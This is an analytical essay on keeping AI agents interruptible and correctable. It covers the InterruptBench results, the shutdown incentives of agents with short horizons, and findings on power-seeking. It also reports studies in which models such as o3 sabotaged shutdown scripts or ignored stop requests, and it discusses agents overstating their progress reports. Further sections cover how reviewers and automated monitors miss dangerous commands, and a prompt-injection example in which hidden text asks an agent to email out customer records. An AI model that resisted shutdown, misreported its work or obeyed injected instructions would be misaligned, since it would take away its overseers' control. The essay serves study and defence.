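When an engineer changes the instructions, the agent has to do more than stop. It has to work out which parts of its earlier work still apply and then continue from wherever it is. The most detailed test of this is InterruptBench, which Zou, Miao and colleagues built from 165 web tasks (*When Users Change Their Mind*, 2026). The tasks run on working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and the shop's management system.

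For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the user's request in three ways. In an addition, the first request leaves out a detail that the user supplies later. In a revision, the first request contains a mistake that the user later corrects. In a retraction, it contains an extra condition that the user later drops. Zou and colleagues checked by hand that the task couldn't be solved correctly without the later message.

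They first ran each agent on the initial request alone and counted its actions. They then replayed the run up to 60% of that length, inserted the user's message and let the agent continue. The agents took one action at a time, such as a click or some typing, and saw the result before taking the next. Each task allowed up to 30 model calls. The message arrived between two actions, so $k$ was effectively 1.

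The table compares agents that received the message with agents that never did, both judged by what the user finally wanted. The percentages come from Zou and colleagues' counts of successful and failed runs.

| Model | Addition: without → with message | Revision: without → with message | Retraction: without → with message |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
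| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Success rates rose quickly over the first ten or so actions after the message, then levelled off. With additions, for example, Opus reached about 50% within ten actions and 55% within thirty, while Sonnet went from roughly 40% to 44%. Adapting took more reasoning but hardly any more actions. The average number of actions changed by less than one for every model with additions, while Haiku's output grew by about 1,700 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

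The agents could fail even when they had noticed the user's message. In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the change and still leave the old starting point in the "From" box, so it reported times for the wrong route. Replanning at every step let the agent use the new instruction in its next decision, but the website still reflected its earlier decisions.

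In another experiment, users sent up to three messages, each containing information the task required. Opus succeeded on 21% of tasks after one message, 36% after two and 42% after three, while DeepSeek fell from 21.2% after two to 20.6% after three. Each message also made the task easier to solve, so these results don't show that frequent interruptions are harmless. Zou and colleagues also conclude that stronger models cope better with late interruptions and weaker models with early ones. That finding needs checking because their table gives identical results for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four interruption positions.

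InterruptBench doesn't include an agent that commits to a long plan, so it can't show how much replanning at every step helps. The runs without the message roughly show what happens when an agent finishes a plan before reading a correction, and for revisions they almost always failed. But a committed agent would eventually read the message and might still repair its work. No run gave the agent the full, correct request from the start, so some failures after an interruption may be on tasks the model couldn't do anyway. The benchmark also contains no stop requests. All six models date from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

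A single step can also take a long time, because many models reason at length before they act. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* that the open-weight model GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on average to solve a programming problem from one benchmark. If an agent with $k = 1$ reads messages only after it finishes reasoning, a request sent at a random point in a six-minute step waits three minutes on average. That is longer than the longest wait in the earlier thirty-click example.

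Wu and colleagues therefore interrupted models in the middle of their reasoning, at points from 10% to 90% of the way through maths and programming problems. They tried three kinds of interruption:

- When they closed the reasoning and demanded an answer, models often carried on reasoning inside the answer, sometimes in the comments of the computer code they were writing. Some answers were up to ten times as long as usual.
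- When they asked for a faster answer, some models gave up reasoning almost at once and answered wrongly. Accuracy on the harder problems fell by up to 30%.
- When they corrected a detail of the problem, accuracy fell by up to 60%, with the largest drops when the correction came late. In about 80% of the resulting errors, the model doubted the correction and went on with the original problem.

Interrupting within a step shortens the wait, but the model receives the correction after doing a lot of reasoning from the old instructions. Starting again would avoid this, but it would usually take more computation than continuing with the correction.

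Adding a short note after the correction removed the problem on the two easier sets of maths problems and reduced it on the harder maths and programming problems. The note was written in the model's voice and stated that the model had verified that the update came from the user, although it hadn't verified anything. Such a note would make the agent easier for an engineer to redirect, but anyone else who could insert text into its reasoning could redirect it in the same way.

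## Whether a short-sighted agent has reason to resist shutdown

Replanning at every step helps an engineer redirect a cooperative agent, but not one that has a reason to disable its stop signal. A short span of concern, $H$, can remove that reason, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

### The argument and its premises

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The agent picks whatever scores best by its goal, and the goal gives no credit for staying switched on as such.
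2. Resisting a stop costs the agent something now, such as the step it spends disabling the signal.
3. The benefit comes later, as reward the agent earns while it would otherwise have been off.
4. The agent doesn't count rewards that arrive that late.

If all four hold, an agent that resists pays a cost and gets nothing it counts in return, so it leaves the signal alone.

The second premise is false when the stop is only a request. Suppose the migrating agent earns 1 for each step of copying and the engineer asks it to stop. It earns 1 in the present step if it ignores the request and 0 if it obeys, so an agent with $H = 1$ keeps copying. The argument works for outside stops, such as killing the program, because the agent would have to spend effort to defeat them. To make a short-sighted agent obey requests, the designer has to reward it for obeying. At least this reward wouldn't lead it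 to make the long detour that Hudson's agent made to trigger extra shutdown requests, because the detour brings reward only later.

The third premise can fail when steps are long. One command might start a script that runs for eight hours, and the script's first line might make it ignore stop signals. The downside and the benefit of ignoring them then fall within the same step, and an agent with $H = 1$ considers both. $H$ is a number of steps, so it doesn't limit how many hours of consequences the agent takes into account.

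### A stop button and a moving window

Planning a few steps ahead is harder to reason about than planning one step ahead. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it runs. A scheduled stop will take effect after $d$ more steps, and until then the agent can block it by taking a one-time penalty of $c = 3$. The agent replans at every step and counts only the next $H$ steps.

If the stop falls within those $H$ steps, leaving the button alone earns $d$ and blocking it earns $H - c$. The agent therefore blocks when

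$$H > c + d$$

The table shows what happens at $H = 6$ as the stop approaches.

| Steps until the stop, $d$ | Reward for leaving the button | Reward for blocking it | Choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | Leave |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Leave |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Either |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Block |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Block |

Between the first row and the last, the agent's window moves, but its information and its rule for choosing stay the same. At $d = 5$ only one step after the stop lies inside the window, and at $d = 2$ four do. An engineer who inspected the agent's plan at $d = 5$ would not find blocking in it, because at that point the agent also rates blocking later as worse than not blocking. It might even prefer to commit in advance to not blocking.

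The agent is safe throughout only if it has no reason to block the stop at the last moment, when $d = 1$. That requires $H \le c + 1$, so the limit on $H$ is 4 in this example. If the agent finds a way to block the stop with $c = 1$, the limit falls to 2. With $c = 0.5$, only $H = 1$ is safe. Raising the reward per step has the same effect as lowering $c$. So a designer who wants to set $H$ above 1 has to know the lowest $c$ of any blocking method the agent will ever find, and a more capable agent will probably find methods with a lower $c$.

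A fixed deadline has a different effect from a moving window. If the agent counts rewards only up to a fixed moment, one step after the scheduled stop, then blocking the stop can never gain it more than 1, however close the stop is, so it never gives up 3 to block. But if the deadline is a hundred steps away and the stop is five steps away, the agent has a reason to block from the beginning.

With a discount factor and no cutoff, the agent values the reward after the stop at $\gamma^d/(1-\gamma)$. At $d = 1$ this exceeds 3 when $\gamma$ is above 0.75, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.7$ would leave the button alone and one with $\gamma = 0.9$ would block it.

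Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a more general version of this trade-off for agents with complete and transitive preferences, meaning that they can rank any two outcomes and their rankings never go in circles. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts should, to be of much use, prefer finding 101 facts at step two to finding 50 at step one. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down right after step one and shutting down after a second step in which it finds nothing. Then it will give up 50 facts at step one to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding 101 facts at step two. More patient agents will give up more. A patient agent that prefers to be off can likewise make sacrifices to get its shutdown button pressed.

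Thornley considers training agents to be impatient a promising idea, but sees a trade-off. A more patient agent can be more useful, but it will also give up more to interfere with its button. An agent with no patience at all would seem to people to be "flailing wildly". For Thornley, the question is whether designers can ensure that interfering with the button actually requires a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make, which in the button example means keeping $c$ high enough.

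### Holtman's short time horizon agent

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives a formal design for an agent of this kind. The agent acts indefinitely, but at every step it models the world as ending after $N$ steps, works out the best policy within that model and takes that policy's first action. It has $k = 1$, while $n$ and $H$ both equal $N$. The model is deliberately wrong, since the real world continues after step $N$.

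Holtman claims three benefits. The first is that the agent never starts a plan to build new capabilities whose benefits come only after more than $N$ steps. This makes it easier for an overseer to foresee where its actions might lead. The button example supports the claim for any single plan, but an agent can still build a capability that becomes useful within $N$ steps, and its next plan starts with that capability in place.

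The second benefit is that mistakes in the reward function about the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. They can affect it later, when the agent's planning window reaches that future, but the delay is still useful if people use it to look for the mistakes.

Holtman's third point is that short-sightedness is a weakness people could exploit if they ever had to fight the agent. For example, they could set a trap that takes more than $N$ steps to close, and the agent wouldn't try to avoid it until late. This helps only if people can plan further ahead than the agent and the agent isn't fast enough to win within $N$ steps. Holtman doesn't list willingness to shut down as a benefit of the short horizon, and uses a different design for the stop button.

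### Why a shorter horizon isn't always safer

Some alignment researchers argue that shortening an agent's horizon can make it more dangerous before it makes it safer. An agent whose goals match people's wishes exactly does best if it cares about the whole future. If the migrating agent cares only about the next day, it might skip the backup and delete old logs to free up disk space, since the harm would appear next week. With a much shorter horizon, the agent eventually becomes too short-sighted to do a lot of damage. An agent with a medium horizon may therefore be worse than one at either extreme.

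How short an agent's horizon must be to remove its reason to resist shutdown depends on what the agent can do within that horizon. An hour is short for an agent that issues one command a minute, but it may be far too long for a system that can run thousands of copies of itself and might do lasting harm in minutes or even seconds. This is one reason some researchers are interested only in extreme forms of myopia, where the agent considers nothing except its current task.

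The first half of the argument depends on the agent having good goals. If its goals are badly wrong, the long-horizon version is already unsafe, and shortening the horizon by any amount may help.

### Power-seeking and farsightedness

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study how common shutdown avoidance is across the many goals an agent could have. They define the power of a state as the average, over a range of possible reward functions $R$, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

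$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\left[\, V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s) \,\right]$$

The subtraction removes the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave, such as being off, has a power of $1/2$. A state where it can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of $2/3$, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

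A small example shows the effect of farsightedness. An agent can either shut down for good or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, and it can stay in any of the rooms forever. All five states have random rewards between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent compares the reward for being off with the reward for being in the corridor, so it shuts down half the time. An agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 compares being off with the best of the three rooms, and it shuts down only about a quarter of the time. For values in between, the probability of shutting down is

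$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma}{4}$$

Turner and colleagues' proofs rely on a kind of symmetry that also exists here. If a reward function makes a fully far-sighted agent prefer being off, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the rooms makes the agent prefer that room. Since there are three rooms to swap with, more reward functions favour staying on than shutting down.

Turner and colleagues prove for every $\gamma$ that most reward functions favour keeping options open, but only in environments with symmetries that they describe as hard to satisfy. Their result about shutdown applies to many more environments, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, the limiting case of $\gamma = 1$. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions would lead such an agent to avoid being caught by a ghost, even if they don't resemble the game's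 score. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

These results support the idea that farsightedness strengthens the tendency to avoid shutdown, but they don't show that a short-sighted agent accepts shutdown. In the corridor example, an agent with $\gamma = 0$ has no bias towards staying on, yet it still stays on half the time because the corridor happens to give more reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that greedier agents might tend to gather power useful in the short term, while far-sighted agents gather power useful in the long term.

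The theorems also count reward functions regardless of how likely developers are to produce them. Thorstad makes this objection to a later theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, which uses a similar swap and requires a sufficiently high $\gamma$. Their argument treats all goals that fit the agent's training as equally likely, regardless of how those goals rank unfamiliar situations. Thorstad replies that an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. By the same reasoning, an agent that has learned to accept shutdown in familiar situations may well accept it in new ones.

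### Language models that resisted on short tasks

Experiments with language models test part of the argument, since some models have resisted shutdown on tasks of only a few steps. The best known come from Palisade Research, which ran Schlatter and colleagues' tests with maths problems. Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that in Palisade's first trials in 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

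Shutdown would only have stopped the models from finishing the remaining problems, and they could prevent it with a command or two, such as renaming the script. In terms of the button example, $c$ was small and $d$ was about 1, so resistance was worthwhile even for a goal that extended only to the end of the problem set. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that only agents with long-range plans resist. They don't show what an agent with $H = 1$ would do, because nobody had tried to give these models goals with such a short horizon.

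Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examines the reasons for the behaviour in a similar environment, where the model also had to submit all its answers at the end. The team counted the model as compliant only if its first action after the shutdown warning was to ask for another problem, which would shut it down. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro over 1,000 runs in each condition.

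| Condition | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---:|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No instruction in advance, but shutdown comes only after it submits its answers | 100% |

The model also failed a run if it tried to save or submit its answers early, so the 93% of runs it failed were not necessarily all sabotage.

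The last row is the most relevant to span of concern. With no task left to finish, the model didn't resist, and neither did o3 or the smaller o4-mini in 500 runs each. We would expect this if the models' concern ended with the task, but also if they simply followed the latest clear instruction. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no instruction about shutdown and did not comply, its output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so some of its behaviour may reveal little about its goals.

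The dispute over these results is mostly about what to call the behaviour. DeepMind's team concluded that unclear instructions explained it better than a survival drive. A reader objected in the comments that the theory of instrumental goals predicts that models will resist shutdown to finish a task, and that models may follow this reasoning but give more weight to explicit instructions. A member of the team replied by distinguishing a narrow version, in which a model resists in order to finish its current task, from a general habit of self-preservation acquired in training. The narrow version only requires a model to care about the next few steps.

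One result suggests a longer horizon. According to Chin, Palisade's models resisted shutdown more when they learned that they would never run again, which shouldn't matter to a model that cares only about its current problems. But a model that expects to run again might also expect to finish the problems later, so the added resistance could still come from concern for the task. The result is also hard to reconcile with DeepMind's finding that the threat of replacement made no difference once the priority was clear.

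Clear instructions to allow shutdown work better in some tests than in others. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with DeepMind's. Zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. For xAI's Grok 4, Thorstad gives a resistance rate of 72% after a plain instruction to allow shutdown and 2% after the most emphatic one, while Chin says that it still resisted about 90% of the time after Palisade strengthened the instruction. These accounts may differ because Palisade tried the instruction both in the user's message and in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives first.

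The ShutdownMod tests inserted stop requests at ten points in each task. If models cared only about the next few steps, they might resist more towards the end, when they could soon finish. Biyani and colleagues found this pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, where non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the beginning to 1.2% near the end. Models also claimed more often that the work was nearly finished. But on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% around the middle and then fell to 1.9%. In recorded sessions with real developers, it hardly changed.

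Even a clear rise wouldn't prove that a model has a short span, because an agent with a long span and a discount factor below 1 also has more to lose as the reward gets closer. In these tests, a model could also resist by issuing the next command, without any extra steps, so even an agent with $H = 1$ might ignore the request, like the migrating agent that earns 1 for another step of copying.

Doubts about who sent the request can also affect compliance. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen. None of these experiments held a task fixed while delaying the benefit of staying on, which measuring $H$ would require.

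### Tolerating shutdown and supporting it

Soares and colleagues list four requirements for corrigibility, and an agent can fail to meet them all even if it doesn't resist. A short-sighted agent does well on some of them and badly on others.

An agent with $H = 1$ only partly meets the first requirement. It tolerates someone stopping it or changing its goal, because it has no reason to use a step defending itself. But it also has no reason to help, for example by pointing out the process to kill when the engineer can't find it.

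The second rules out manipulation and deception. A short-sighted agent has no reason to build trust now to exploit next month, but it can have a reason to tell lies that benefit it immediately. If the migrating agent is rewarded based on the rating of its latest progress report, it has a reason to overstate its work in that report, and it doesn't consider what happens if someone finds out tomorrow.

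Short-sighted agents do worst on the third requirement, repairing safety measures. Suppose the stop signal breaks by accident. Fixing it takes a step now and helps only if someone wants to stop the agent later. The agent doesn't consider later steps, so it has no reason to repair the signal, just as it has no reason to disable it. Reporting the fault also takes effort and brings the agent no reward. The agent may also break the signal as a side effect of its work, for instance by closing a monitoring program to free up memory for the next batch of records.

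Fourth, the agent must preserve people's control over any systems it creates. Short-sightedness might reduce the number of helpers an agent builds, since most take time to become useful. But if starting a helper earns a reward right away, what the helper does afterwards doesn't affect the agent's choice. It might launch another agent instructed to finish the migration whatever happens, and that agent could give weight to outcomes far in the future. Adding a way to stop it would take extra work for no immediate gain.

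In Carey and Everitt's formal model, a system has shut down only if it and all its sub-agents have stopped. They treat the agent's decision to obey as separate from the shutdown. By this standard, the migrating agent hasn't shut down if it halts at once but its overnight script keeps copying. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), Carey and Everitt's strongest definition also requires the agent to ensure that it receives a shutdown command whenever people would be better off if it weren't running. An agent that ignores the future has no reason to warn anyone about later harm.

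A designer could reward a short-sighted agent for every repair, warning and stop check as it happens. The designer would then have to anticipate which safeguards will matter, because the agent has no reason of its own to look for safeguards that go unrewarded.

### Deferring because the goal is uncertain

An agent can also have a positive reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants whatever a particular person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

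Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth $-10$. Its options compare as follows:

- Acting immediately is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4$.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$ if the person knows which case is true and chooses correctly.

The robot waits because the off switch gives it information. It would give up as much as 3 in value, the difference between 7 and 4, to repair a broken switch, whereas a short-sighted agent would leave it broken.

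The robot has less reason to wait if the person makes mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth $7 - 10e$, so the robot does better by acting immediately once $e$ exceeds 30%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The robot also has less reason to wait as it grows more certain of the action's value. If it is sure the action is worth 10, it loses by waiting whenever there is any chance that the person will wrongly stop it.

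Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent that regards its goal as settled, and trusts its own ability to carry it out, has an incentive to reduce people's power to overrule it. The incentive reverses for an agent that is uncertain about its goal, as long as its uncertainty is well calibrated and the people overseeing it choose sensibly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists someone and each possible action comes with an instruction to shut down or not.

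This kind of deference doesn't require an agent to care only about the near future, and may work worse if it does. Thorstad argues that a shutdown request is a credible sign that carrying on could end in catastrophe, so an agent that cares about people should update its beliefs and stop. But an agent with $H = 1$ doesn't count a catastrophe fifty steps away, so making an uncertain agent that short-sighted would take away part of its reason to defer.

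### Learning and planning that ignore interruptions

Another approach lets the agent give weight to the distant future but keeps interruptions out of its calculations. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong set out a theory of such "safely interruptible" agents, and Chin summarises its aim as making an agent indifferent to interruption. In 2021, Langlois and Everitt studied how learning agents respond when someone overrides their actions.

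The difference between two standard learning rules shows how this can work. Suppose the migrating agent can use a fast server or a slow one. Finishing on the fast server earns a reward of 10, but the engineer interrupts half of those runs by forcing the agent to halt, which earns 0. Finishing on the slow server earns 7, and nobody interrupts those runs.

A rule called Sarsa learns from the action that the agent actually takes next, $a_{t+1}$, even if someone forced it to. It moves its estimate of an action's value towards

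$$r_t + \gamma Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

where $Q(s, a)$ is the estimated value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Without discounting, its estimate for the fast server settles around $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$. That is less than 7, so the agent learns to use the slow server, where nobody interrupts it.

Q-learning replaces the actual next action with the best one available:

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a)$$

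This agent's estimate for the fast server is 10, because finishing is still the best action in that state no matter how often the engineer forces it to halt. It keeps using the fast server and doesn't learn to avoid the engineer. Both agents can have the same long span of concern.

This works only if the learning rule treats the interruption as replacing the agent's action. If the engineer cuts the server's power instead, Q-learning takes the interruption into account like any other change in the world. The rule also gives the agent no reason to repair a broken stop signal.

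Holtman's design for a stop button applies the same idea to planning. The agent plans using a model of the world in which pressing the button has no effect, although in reality pressing it makes the agent stop. The agent therefore has no direct reason to guard the button, however far ahead it plans.

The agent may still have indirect reasons to resist shutdown. Holtman imagines an agent that earns rewards for making paperclips and considers threatening people until they help. Its model would correctly predict that the threats work better if people can't reach the button. The design also includes two automatic stops. One acts after a fixed running time, in case people become unable to oversee the agent. The other acts when the agent's expected reward rises above a set limit, which is meant to catch a sudden jump in its intelligence or power. That limit might also help against threats, because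 a plan to threaten people that looked very likely to succeed could push the expected reward over the limit and stop the agent before it took the first step.

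## Overseeing single steps compared with reviewing whole plans

Even if an agent always stops when told to, someone has to notice when it should be stopped. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, studies how easily people can do this. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well we can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Good monitoring should catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A mistake or an unauthorised action can show up in a single step, but a strategy usually takes several.

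### Judging one step at a time

Suppose the migrating agent proposes creating a second administrator account on the new database, and the engineer has to decide whether to allow it. If the agent's objective covers only the current step, the account can only serve a purpose within that step, such as getting past a permission error. The engineer checks that the error is real and that the account is a reasonable fix. If the objective covers the whole migration, the account might also be meant for next week's switchover, or for keeping the agent's access after the engineer withdraws it, and the command would look the same in each case. This is why Holtman expects an agent with a short planning window to be easier to predict.

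A small $k$ doesn't narrow down the agent's purposes in this way, and the engineer may learn less about them than from a written plan.

Replanning often helps the engineer catch mistakes early. Suppose the old database writes 3 April 2019 as 03/04/2019, and the new one reads that as 4 March. The line "copy the records in twenty batches" looks fine in a plan, because the mistake appears only in the results. If the engineer checks after each batch and has a 30% chance of spotting the wrong dates each time, the agent will have copied $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ batches on average by the time the engineer notices. If the engineer checks only at the end, all twenty batches will be wrong. The engineer could also watch the output of a script fixed in advance, but an agent that replans after each batch can act on the correction straight away.

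*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers increasingly score individual steps. It warns that if developers train and evaluate agents with similar step-level scores, training and evaluation may share the same assumptions about what counts as progress. For example, an overseer who measures progress by the number of records copied would score a batch as a success even if its dates were wrong.

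### Acceptable steps with an unacceptable result

A reviewer who checks steps separately can miss harm that builds up across them. Suppose the company starts with three copies of its customer records: the old database, a backup from last night and one from last week. The agent copies everything to the new database and, at different points, asks to run three commands.

| Command | Why a reviewer might allow it | Older copies left |
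|---|---|---:|
| Delete last week's backup to free disk space | Last night's backup is more recent | 2 |
| Delete last night's backup, which lacks today's orders | The old database is up to date | 1 |
| Delete the old database | The new database has the same number of records | 0 |

Each of the first two approvals relied on a copy that the next command deleted. The company is left with only the new database, which has wrong dates, and nothing to restore from. This can happen without the agent having a hidden purpose. An agent with $H = 1$ might do the same, because each deletion frees disk space right away.

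Small risks add up in a similar way. Suppose a reviewer allows any command with at most a 1% chance of losing data. If the agent runs fifty such commands and the risks are independent, the chance of losing data at some point is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

The reviewer could keep a running total of the risk and refuse any command that would push it above 5%. That would allow the first five commands, but the agent might need the sixth more than one of those.

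Data about single actions don't show what those actions do in combination. In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic rated almost a million actions that agents took through its public API and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. Anthropic acknowledges that it had to analyse these actions in isolation and couldn't reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences.

### Reading, editing and enforcing a plan

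If the agent writes out a plan first, all three deletions appear on one page. The engineer can strike out the second, postpone the third by a month and approve the rest before the agent has changed anything.

An approved plan also makes departures easier to detect. The harness can compare each command with the plan and pause at the first one that isn't in it. A command that creates a second administrator account would trigger a pause without anyone having to guess its purpose. The date conversion that the agent adds when the sixth batch fails would also trigger one, because a simple comparison can't tell a sensible repair from a dangerous change. If the plan has 26 commands and the agent departs from it once, the engineer does two reviews instead of 26. If something unexpected happens every few steps, the engineer has to review a new plan each time, which may take longer than approving single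 commands.

The engineer can only review what the plan spells out, and a step like "Clean up afterwards" could cover all three deletions. Even a detailed plan may list actions without giving the reasons for them, so a far-sighted agent may have purposes that the engineer can't see. The agent may also depart from the plan unless the harness enforces it.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

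Fixing a plan early can also help defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message in the hope that an agent will follow them. Suppose someone writes in the comments field of a customer's record that any AI reading it should email the whole customer list to an outside address. An agent that chooses each command after reading the last result might follow that instruction.

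The plan-then-execute pattern guards against this:

1. The planner receives the engineer's request and a list of available tools, but no customer records.
2. It writes the full sequence of actions, including details such as who will receive any emails.
3. The harness fixes the sequence.
4. The agent carries it out. It can now read the records, but nothing in them can add an action.

The plan doesn't include emailing the customer list, so the agent can't do that even if the hidden text fools it. The pattern protects the choice of actions but not everything the agent produces. If the plan includes sending the manager a summary of customer comments, the hidden text might still make the summary false.

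A fixed plan makes the agent less adaptable. When the sixth batch fails, the agent can't invent a date conversion. The planner could have included a branch for this case, but only if it had predicted the failure. The harness could also send the planner a fixed error code, such as "date format rejected", and let it try again without seeing the record. For anything less predictable, the agent has to go back to the engineer. A small $k$ directly weakens security here, because each time the agent replans after reading untrusted text, that text can influence the plan again.

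The alternative to reviewing a whole plan is to let the agent adapt as it works, with each action screened. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's auto mode, where a separate model checks risky actions before they run and another check looks for hidden instructions in what the agent reads. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding tool with automatic review.

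Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, responded in August 2026 that he would like more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. If screening works as well as Anthropic's results suggest, many users will not want to give up adaptability for a fixed plan. But a fixed plan blocks unlisted actions even when the screening model makes a mistake, which is valuable if a single mistake could cause serious harm.

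### How people oversee agents in practice

Step review works only if someone pays attention to the steps. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. On the public interface, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

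Frequent approval requests can also wear down reviewers' attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study to measure how well people review commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed only six that a tester had caught, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

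This evidence is about typical users rather than careful experts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its own product. Willison nevertheless accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't review those steps safely. Anthropic still recommends that people check the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

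More review points don't make up for such low attention. Suppose a harmful plan needs three dangerous commands and a reviewer has a 13.6% chance of catching each, independently of the others. The chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.864^3 \approx 36\%$$

At the 5% rate for long sessions, it is only 14%.

People seem to engage more with whole plans than with single steps. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But someone might reject a safe plan to get a different design, so these rates don't measure how well people spot danger. Anthropic doesn't report a fairer test, such as inserting a dangerous step into some plans and counting how many reviewers notice.

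The agent's own questions are often about which plan to follow. When Claude Code stopped work by itself, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to ask for approval of an action. Users mostly interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and only 5% of their interruptions were to change the requirements.

Automated review avoids reviewer fatigue but can misjudge what the user agreed to. In an earlier version of Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted.

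In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. If a plan listed the overwriting as a separate step, the user would either approve or remove it, which would settle whether they had consented. This suggests that automated reviewers should be given the approved plan as well as the user's original request.

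### Whether written reasoning reveals longer aims

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the migrating agent wrote that it wanted the administrator account so it could keep its access next month, the engineer would learn this a month early. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers monitor such reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

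Later that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) described 13 evaluations of how much a monitor can learn this way. In some, researchers changed something in the model's surroundings and tested whether the monitor could tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour had changed. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked much better than looking at actions and final answers alone. Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor.

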